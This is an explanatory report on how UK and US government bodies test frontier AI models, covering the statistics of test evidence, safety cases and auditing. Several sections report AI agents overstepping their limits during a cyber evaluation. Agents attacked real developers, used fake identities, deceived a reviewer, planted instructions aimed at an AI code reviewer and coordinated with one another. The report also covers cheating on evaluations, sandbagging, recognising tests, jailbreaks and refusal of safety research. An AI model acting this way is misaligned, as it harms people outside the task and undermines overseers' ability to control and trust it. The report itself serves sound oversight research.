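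One of AISI's ranges imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not complete a second range, which imitates an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that its ranges had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so the results did not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

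The test confirmed Anthropic's main claim, that the model was a large advance in hacking. It also let the government make a comparison that Anthropic could not easily make, because AISI can run the same range on unreleased models from rival companies. Soon afterwards, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attacks. Tech Jack Solutions later reported that Mythos succeeded about 6 in 10 times on the company network and 3 in 10 on the industrial one, but it could not confirm these figures. With so few attempts, a rise from 3 to 6 could also be due to chance.

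*UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both got through Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range so far, although experts had found no complete route through it. Testers usually know the solution to the tasks they set, but here AISI learned from the models' attempts that a route existed.

Again, OpenAI had already given the warning. Gooding notes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The Zero Energy result supports that rating and adds a fact that OpenAI could not have supplied, since the range belongs to AISI. But Kovacs reported the result on 2 December, three months after GPT-6 Astra's release.

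### The test that reached real people

On 21 July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Four days later, agents in one of those evaluations began acting against real people.

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It ran seven models on them a total of 122 times, asking each agent to retrieve a protected piece of data from the simulated network. To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. It also connected the agents to the open internet so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, these choices were common practice in frontier AI testing.

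In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet. Nine were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, or about one in five, and the tenth was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models did nothing similar in their 44 combined runs. AISI counted 19 separate actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by Sol, but many belonged to a single sustained effort by one agent.

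That agent first tried to solve the challenge by permitted means and failed. It then concluded, without properly checking, that the target network depended on software from a project on GitHub, a platform where programmers share code. The project's owners had nothing to do with the test. The agent submitted malicious code to the project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts that when a reviewer objected, the agent called the problem an "honest mistake" and pretended to correct it while trying to add the malicious code again. The maintainer refused the code, and the agent continued until it reached its usage limit.

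AISI also found that agents could help one another over the internet, even though it had treated its 122 runs as separate trials. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these accounts.

AISI noticed the behaviour on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. By then the behaviour had been going on for up to three days, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Its investigation found no resulting harm, but AISI acknowledged that in several cases alert people, rather than any technical barrier, had narrowly prevented it.

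AISI had also made mistakes in designing the test. Some instructions barred agents from the network they needed for the intended solution, so the task looked impossible without breaking the rules. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 attacked the forbidden network in 7 of the 10 runs with these instructions. But the faulty instructions don't explain all the unauthorised action, because in some runs an agent took such action even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

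The instructions also set a vague boundary. OpenAI points out that they identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI had not thought it necessary to tell models with safety training not to interfere with people outside the test.

### Why AISI stopped testing

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months. It promised to make three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring that could flag or block an agent's actions, and a review of its test design. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its work. It described the changes as a first phase.

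The pause partly overlapped with the White House's hold on new models, so in late September AISI had too little access to new models and too few safe places to run its riskiest tests. Other testing continued, including the simulations with GPT-6 Astra.

By early August, AISI had also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for earlier incidents it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It arranged for METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, to review the incident independently. A government tester can make the same kinds of mistakes as a developer, and AISI would have had a much weaker case for asking companies to accept outside scrutiny if it had refused such scrutiny itself.

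Developers had discovered similar behaviour themselves. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that on 30 July the company reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic later raised the count to four. It had told the models in those cases that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

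AISI found conduct by Mythos 5 that Anthropic had not reported, though AISI was not the first to find that agents could attack strangers during a test. Before the incident, Anthropic had described the model's behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8. A reader of that description would not have expected the model to use fake identities and campaign against a volunteer programmer. The incident doesn't prove that the description was false, because the comparison summarised many kinds of behaviour and AISI's test used unusual conditions. But the incident suggests that Anthropic's tests had missed something important, which AISI's test was not designed to find either.

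### Two investigations of the same model

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations into largely the same question: whether Mythos 5 knew it was attacking real people and, if so, why it carried on.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation, observed how Mythos 5 behaved when put through it again, and separately asked the model about the limits of its task. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. AISI repeatedly edited the model's summary of events to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, but this did not reduce the rate of attacks.

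Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 at different points in the original transcript. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports that the model stopped on its own in only 2% of continuations from the middle or later stages of the attack. When researchers added evidence that the developers were real, it stopped in 5%. XenoSpectrum notes that it was more likely to hold back if it recognised the harm early.

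Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count of nine runs out of 43 and also covers the eight less serious ones. In six of these, Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed the password of the computer running the evaluation. In five, it tried to plant instructions to influence an AI system that it expected to review its code.

The two organisations agreed about what the model had done and that newer models did much less of it, but they disagreed about why. Anthropic suggested that better training might have helped. AISI could not rule out that the newer models were careful only because they recognised a test. An official deciding whether to trust the newer models would need to know which explanation was right, and Anthropic's account alone would have made the case for better training look stronger than it was.

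Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from companies other than Anthropic, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. They advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 had reasoned that way while acting against real people.

### OpenAI's improved model did worse on one test

That advice affects how to read AISI's simulations with GPT-6 Astra. The model had often considered that the setting might be fake, but after the July incident, this is a weaker excuse for its malicious actions there.

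OpenAI had said that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. On 28 September, AISI reported that in its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack corrupts software that the real target relies on.

Both statements can be true because OpenAI was averaging over many tests. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 5% of runs in each of ten situations, and its successor breaks them in 1% of runs in nine of those situations and 12% in the tenth. The average falls from 5% to 2.1%, so a statement like OpenAI's would be correct, but someone who maintains open-source software would care mostly about the tenth situation.

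OpenAI did not hide AISI's numbers, and it had softened its system card before AISI published its separate account. Six days after the release, it added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. AISI's finding illustrates why that warning was needed.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed instance of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in safety-related research, which could inconvenience a company that relies on them for it.

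### What the Americans published about Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones, using 19 benchmarks. The American models were better at almost everything, especially software engineering and hacking. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

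That month, DeepSeek had described R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as that of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. CAISI tested a later version of R1 against newer American models, so its results don't directly contradict that description. But they gave potential customers a much clearer idea of the risk.

CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission to test its models because they are open-weight. The findings suited the US government, which wanted other countries to choose American AI. They could still be right, but they would be more convincing if a foreign tester confirmed them.

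In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking. AISI also found that two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The Chinese models were still behind, as the Americans had reported, but the gap had shrunk since 2025, when it was six to ten months for most of the year.

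### Where the tests corrected developers

The table compares the main results with what the developer had said.

| Subject | What the developer had said | What the government body found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in ChatGPT Agent | Engineers thought they were useless to an attacker | An attack that worked about half the time | Corrected |
| Mythos 5's behaviour | Roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 | Unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs | Added a serious problem |
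| GPT-6 Astra's behaviour | Breaks restrictions less often overall | More supply-chain attacks than earlier OpenAI models | Qualified |
| Mythos Preview's hacking | A large advance | Completed a 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts | Confirmed |
| GPT-6 Astra's hacking | At OpenAI's "Critical" level | Beat AISI's hardest range | Confirmed |
| Stronger safeguards | Harder to jailbreak than before | 40 times the effort in one comparison, but every system broke | Confirmed, with limits |
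| Biology and chemistry | Varies by model | Scores above those of people with PhDs | Can't be compared |

Government tests mostly confirmed what developers had said about their models' hacking ability. This is unsurprising because a company can gain from reporting that its model is powerful, even when the report is also a warning. The tests' corrections and additions concerned safeguards and behaviour, where companies would rather report good news. Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts roughly this pattern, though seven cases are too few to test it.

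The public can't tell whether governments have corrected developers' assessments of biological risk. AISI may have told a company privately that its weapons assessment was wrong, and the company may have added safeguards before release. If so, the public would not know about the programme's most valuable result. It's also possible that AISI agreed with the companies. Publishing the dangerous details would be irresponsible, but AISI could safely say how often its conclusions differed from the developers'.

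### A discovery that officials could confirm

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), so outsiders could not judge from it whether the weaknesses were real.

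Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed by the same day that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Like the companies, it saw no immediate threat. The US government had briefed the agency, so it already had some information to work from, and it is unclear how long it had studied the findings before speaking publicly.

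Governments have employed expert cryptographers for generations. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the parent body of Britain's cybersecurity agency, worked out the basis of modern public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, several years before academics published it. GCHQ's staff do the kind of research they have to judge, as Cohen and Levinthal would recommend. The government also has its own secrets to protect, so it has a reason to keep paying for this expertise between crises.

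A mathematical discovery is also often much easier to check than to make. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm in a few seconds that 83 times 97 is the answer. Checking a real weakness in an encryption system takes far more skill, but an expert who has the method can work through the argument or try the attack. A biologist has no equivalent calculation for checking Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 can't replace a weapons expert.

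## How much can a test result prove about a model's safety?

Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. One success was enough to prove that it could, but failures would have been much weaker evidence that it couldn't. A model with a 30% success rate has about a one-in-three chance of failing three attempts in a row, so if AISI had stopped after three, it might easily have concluded that the attack was beyond the model. Most capability claims that matter for safety are claims that a model can't do something, so a government that checks them has to know how strongly failed attempts support them.

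### A flag and a pass

Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous in a particular way, and a test flags 60% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 60 dangerous ones and 45 safe ones, so a flagged model has a 57% chance of being dangerous. It passes 40 dangerous models and 855 safe ones, so a model that passes still has a 4.5% chance of being dangerous. A flag therefore raises the estimated chance of danger almost sixfold, while a pass only roughly halves it.

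Now suppose that some dangerous models detect the test and behave differently, so that it flags only 20% of all dangerous models. A model that passes then still has an 8.6% chance of being dangerous, barely below the 10% that officials started with. The table also shows two ways of improving the original test.

| Test | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Danger after a flag | Danger after a pass |
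|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 5% | 57% | 4.5% |
| Some models recognise it | 20% | 5% | 31% | 8.6% |
| Original, with most false alarms removed | 60% | 0.5% | 93% | 4.3% |
| Two unrelated tests like the original | 84% | 10% | 49% | 1.9% |

Testers can remove many false alarms by reading the transcripts. For example, a model that found the answer to a hacking exercise online hasn't shown that it can hack, and AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. But removing false alarms makes almost no difference to how strongly a pass indicates that a model is safe. Testers have to catch more of the dangerous models to make a pass stronger evidence of safety.

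A second test can catch problems the developer's test missed only if it has different blind spots, so a new test is usually worth more than a rerun.

### Three hundred clean runs

Many claims about a model's behaviour are based on tests in which it never misbehaved. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if something never happens in n runs, a tester can be 95% confident that its true rate is no higher than about 3 divided by n. After 300 clean runs, that limit is 1%. A model that misbehaves 1% of the time has a 99% chance of getting through one run without misbehaving, but only about a 5% chance of getting through all 300 (0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times).

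A model that misbehaves on up to 1% of tasks could do so 10,000 times a day if customers gave it a million tasks a day. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take three million test runs without misbehavior. At $100 of computing per run, that would cost $300 million, more than three times AISI's annual budget.

The rule also assumes that the test runs resemble real use. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, GPT-6 Astra's malicious runs almost disappeared. Anyone who had tested only the stricter wording would have badly underestimated the problem under the looser one, even with more runs.

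### Tests that stop too early

An agent reads and writes tokens, which are fragments of words, and testers usually cap how many it can use. If it reaches the cap, they record a failure. *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 briefing from AISI, reports what happened when researchers raised the cap. About 8% of AISI's narrow hacking tasks required at least 10 million tokens, and some took 50 million. No model completed the simulated company network with less than 30 million, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have accurately reported that every model failed that test.

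Low token caps hide the most worrying abilities first, because tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for work that takes a skilled person an hour, and billions for a week's work. It measures hacking ability by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. A company with a danger threshold of one working day could put the same model above or below it by choosing the token cap.

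Newer models also gain more from a bigger token budget, so a low cap makes progress look slower. AISI had estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. That increase would shorten a 4.7-month doubling time to 2.9 months.

AISI therefore wants testers to report a curve that plots the score against the token budget. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the model could probably score higher with a larger budget. If it has levelled off, more tokens probably won't help, although better tools might. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when agents can check their own work, for instance by running code. Small budgets are therefore probably a bigger problem in hacking tests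 than in written biology tests.

Even a generous token budget for testing can later become too small. At $2 per million tokens, a 50-million-token attempt costs $100, which a criminal gang could afford many times over. If prices fall tenfold, the gang can afford token budgets that no tester tried before the model's release.

Short testing windows cause a similar problem. Suppose a team would need ten working days on average to find a particular way around a model's safeguards, with the same chance of success each day. The team would find the flaw about 26% of the time in a three-day window, like the one Apollo Research had with Astra, and about 78% of the time in three working weeks. In the example with 1,000 models, a model that passed would have an 8% chance of being dangerous after three days of testing and a 2.5% chance after three weeks.

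More time and tokens achieve little if testers don't know how to bring out what a model can do. Testers can measure their own skill by looking for an ability that someone has deliberately hidden. AISI's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team trained some models to underperform and another team tried to identify them, but couldn't do so reliably. A little further training on the task restored those models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models too, which made it a poor way to tell them apart. For a government that wants to know the most a model can do, restoring full performance matters more than identifying which models were trained to underperform. The government therefore has good reason to ask for permission to train a model further as well as query it.

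### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test, but language models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because they train on a great deal of text about AI and how people test it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. Both the models and the humans did better with transcripts of agents using tools than with ordinary chats. However, a model that can identify a test when asked doesn't necessarily behave differently during one.

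*Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by a researcher who joined OpenAI almost five years ago, argues that models are becoming so aware of their situation that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how they would behave without human control. It says models will increasingly seem to have the aims their developers intended, whether or not they do.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) draws a related distinction between two kinds of secrecy. Some American courts use a statistical tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its method is a trade secret, so a court could solve much of the problem by ordering the company to disclose it. Rost argues that disclosure doesn't work for a system that detects evaluations and adjusts its behaviour, even if inspectors get its weights and training logs. The article compares only six oversight arrangements,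 including AISI, and Rost alone rated them, so its broader conclusions are tentative.

The evidence so far supports a narrower conclusion than *Personal Statement on AI Risk* draws. Astra often suspected that AISI's exercise was a simulation but still sometimes attacked, so testers can evidently still catch bad behaviour in models that suspect a test. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, so AISI couldn't tell whether newer Claude models had improved or had only recognised the exercise.

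A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is, because it may attack as if it were playing a game if it believes nobody is real. Mythos 5's attacks on real people weaken this explanation. It also never applied to capability, since a model that breaks into a simulated network has the skill whether or not it thinks the network is real.

More realistic tests may be harder for models to recognise, but they can also be dangerous. After the July incident, AISI tightened controls on the internet access that had made its hacking tests realistic. Those controls make the tests safer for the public, though they may also make them easier to recognise. Developers can avoid this problem by studying how their models behave with real customers, but governments would need the developers' logs to do the same.

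### Tests that have become too easy

A test can also miss danger if every new model does well on it. If last year's model completed 97% of the tasks and this year's completes 99%, the new model might be slightly better or several times better. A developer could then call the two "comparable", and the test couldn't disprove it.

Some of AISI's hacking tasks became too easy in 2026. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed nearly all of the longest tasks in one set, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, they would have succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a reliable time horizon. AISI used the cap partly for this reason, even though a small token budget hides models' ability.

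METR has had to write harder tasks too. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of tasks with checkable answers. METR's horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, so it isn't directly comparable with AISI's 80% figure. METR found that horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a test whose longest tasks are four times today's horizons would last about seven months.

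Harder tasks also take longer to prepare. For a 27-hour task, testers must either pay several skilled people to work on it for most of a working week each, or estimate how long it would take them. Work that takes weeks often has no single right answer, so someone has to judge the quality of the result, as graders did in Anthropic's bacteriophage study.

### Claims that testing can't settle

Even a good test cannot prove some safety claims. A developer might claim that its model will never help a coup, sabotage its own successor or attack a hospital during a war. Testers can simulate those situations, but they have to guess what the real ones would look like. If a model behaves badly only under a combination of circumstances that nobody thought to simulate, testers will not find the behavior even in a million runs.

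Agents can also affect one another, as some did in AISI's July evaluation, so a test of one agent working alone won't reveal how a group behaves.

Testing a model can't settle claims about the company's conduct either, such as whether it will pause when it reaches its danger threshold. That depends on its managers, its rivals and perhaps its finances. Testing also can't establish how much danger is acceptable. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that this decision must ultimately rest with the government, accountable to Parliament.

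### Safety cases

No single test is enough, so a developer has to combine many kinds of evidence. It can do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, open to challenge, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Operators of nuclear plants, railways and other hazardous systems have used safety cases for decades.

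A safety case starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. For example, a developer might claim that releasing a model adds acceptably little risk of a biological attack. It could argue that the model gives novices little useful help, and that filters would block any help it could give. A trial with novices would support the first argument, and attempts to get past the filters would support the second. Both arguments rest on assumptions that the developer should write down, such as that the volunteers resemble real attackers and that nobody will steal the weights and remove the filters. A reviewer can then see that weak security at the company would undermine the claim about biological risk.

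The structure also shows whether two arguments are independent. If each has a 10% chance of being wrong and they fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But suppose the same team ran both sets of tests, and half of each argument's 10% comes from the possibility that this team didn't try hard enough. Then both arguments fail together about 5% of the time, roughly five times as often as if they were independent.

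A safety case can become paperwork that nobody uses to look for danger. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and that they had left more than 40% of the hazards open. A proper review before the accident could have found the design flaws that probably caused the fire.

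OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, would require structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI can soon match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Starting during training is an improvement, since a company may use a model internally for months before release. But if the company also judges its own case, the public still has to rely on the company's word.

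In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* recommended that governments encourage companies to share their safety cases, fund research on them, and consider using them to check whether companies comply with future rules. Britain does not require safety cases, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the absence of safety evidence before release as the fifth of the ten gaps it identifies.

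To judge a safety case, a government reviewer would need:

- an official standard for acceptable risk, because "acceptably safe" otherwise means whatever the developer wants;
- the evidence behind each claim, including tests that went badly and tests the developer abandoned;
- specialists who can think of hazards that the case leaves out, and can run a new test when an argument depends on a doubtful one;
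- access to the company's records and staff, for the parts about security and process;
- the power to send the case back, and notice of any change to the model that could invalidate it.

AISI could already supply many of the specialists needed, but most of the other requirements depend on law or on companies' goodwill. Reviewers would also need time, since a case that combines biology, security and agent behaviour could take several teams weeks to examine.

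### AISI's warning to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham about the growing risks of AI, and he published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". They found "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". The directors believed AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, but described themselves as "highly uncertain".

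The letter is a notable admission from a body that has spent three years testing models, though a lack of evidence that safety techniques will work isn't evidence that they will fail. It also fits what AISI has published about its own methods. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that AISI had estimated that the length of hacking task models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February, newer models had brought that estimate below five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. There has therefore been little time to show that a technique AISI checked on the models of early 2026 also works on their successors.

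AISI set out its priorities in October. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that progress has outpaced several of companies' risk management practices, especially because dangers now emerge earlier, during a model's development. AISI wants to work out better practices with developers and others, which could later become formal technical standards, but it isn't trying to impose requirements. This shifts some of its attention from finished models to how companies build them, since a test before release comes too late for dangers that emerge during development. The Prime Minister's Office has since promised that AISI will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

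AISI is also trying to define the smallest computing budget that gives an informative result, and to predict from runs that use little computing power how a model would do in runs that use much more. If the predictions work, a small institute could skip many of the longest runs. The international network of institutes completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Common methods would make it easier to tell whether two institutes disagree about a model or have only tested it with different computing budgets.

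### Why imperfect tests are still useful

Officials have to make decisions whether or not the tests are good. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says AISI's findings are part of its everyday dealings with companies and security agencies, and have helped strengthen safeguards in real systems. A test that finds one serious flaw before release is useful even if it misses two others.

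A test's usefulness depends on the decision it informs. In the example of the 1,000 models, officials might accept a 5% chance that a model is dangerous. Without a test, they should hold back every model, because the chance is 10%. With the original test, they can release the models that pass, because the chance for those is 4.5%. If models have learned to recognise the test, the chance after a pass is 8.6%, so passing no longer justifies release.

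Suppose instead that officials will tolerate a 20% chance of danger, so they would release every model if they had no test. Even the weakened test is now worth running, because a flag raises the chance of danger to 31% and officials would hold the flagged models back. They would stop 20 of the 100 dangerous models and delay 45 safe ones. For a danger as serious as a pandemic, that could be well worth the delays.

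A weak test can therefore justify adding a safeguard even if it can't justify removing one. A government could review Anthropic's decision not to strengthen Fable 5.1's biological safeguards without having to prove that the model was dangerous. It could ask how likely Anthropic's tests were to detect a dangerous model, and whether the drawbacks of stronger safeguards would be smaller than the harm if Anthropic was wrong.

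## Can outside auditors do the checking for governments?

A government without enough specialists to review safety cases could leave much of the work to private auditors, as investors rely on accountants to check companies' books. A third-party auditor is a private or non-profit body, separate from both the developer and the government, that examines a developer's models or practices. Illinois will require such audits from 2028, and proposals in Washington would go further. The obvious weakness is that companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. An experiment in India tested audits in which companies did neither.

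### What outside evaluators do now

METR and Apollo Research are two of the best-known outside evaluators of frontier models. METR tests agents and reviews developers' arguments about risk. Apollo focuses on deceptive behaviour.

METR is funded by donations. It has said it doesn't take payment from developers for evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. Apollo started in 2023 with philanthropic grants, and in 2025 it published research with OpenAI on training models not to scheme against their users. That could make it awkward for Apollo to report that a training method it had worked on had failed, though it doesn't make Apollo's tests biased.

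According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually share non-public information under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 unusually disclosed one such term, which was that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text because METR had received sensitive information. Readers could then allow for OpenAI's influence, but they couldn't tell what OpenAI would have done with a damaging report.

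Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and disagreed mildly with its developer, OpenAI, over the results. Apollo refused to count the model's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence of safety. OpenAI published that conclusion, but outsiders don't know whether its contract with Apollo required it to.

Many other people test models without any contract. Bommasani and colleagues argued in their 2025 report for California that outside researchers can offer more people, a wider range of expertise and more independence than a company's own team. But a company's terms of service may let it suspend or sue someone who tries to break its safeguards. The California report therefore recommended a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for researchers who test in good faith. Because these researchers have only the public version of a model, they can check whether its safeguards hold but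 not what the company did internally.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies as well as models, because a company can cause harm with a model it never releases. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers know how far to trust an audit.

At the first level, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. Depending on the audit, they might need to examine the model's internals, training records, the allocation of computing power and minutes of decisions, and to interview staff. At the third, auditors take even less on trust. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the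 company.

OpenAI says it paused noncompliant internal uses of Astra, and how well an auditor could check this depends on the level of the audit. A first-level auditor would probably have to accept the statement. A second-level auditor could read the logs and question the engineers, while a fourth-level auditor would have to be sure that nobody had faked the logs.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second level soon for the most advanced developers. They concede that the third and fourth aren't yet feasible. Labeling audits by level would still be useful now, because a company couldn't present a three-day test as a full audit. Auditors would also state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding when those assumptions no longer held, for instance after a major change to the model.

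Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that might gain from more demand for audits, including METR, Apollo and the product-testing company UL Solutions. Their experience makes the proposal better informed, but lawmakers should look for other evidence that private auditing works.

### What happened when factories couldn't choose their auditors

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid an auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases.

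Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could be struck off. Despite these rules, many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements, since factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant.

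Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was all 473 factories that qualified for these audits in two industrial regions. They randomly chose 233 to work under new rules in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

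- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

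Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also visited a sample of factories still under the old rules. Auditors had reported 93% of those factories as within the legal limit for soot and other airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% above it. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as meeting the standard. The new rules cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

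The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. Part of that difference came from a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules, and the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the worst polluters made almost all the cuts.

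The way the regulator enforced the limits probably explains why. It threatened to close a factory, or cut off its power, in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a reading was above ten times the limit. Honest audits changed factories' behaviour mainly where managers had reason to fear the regulator.

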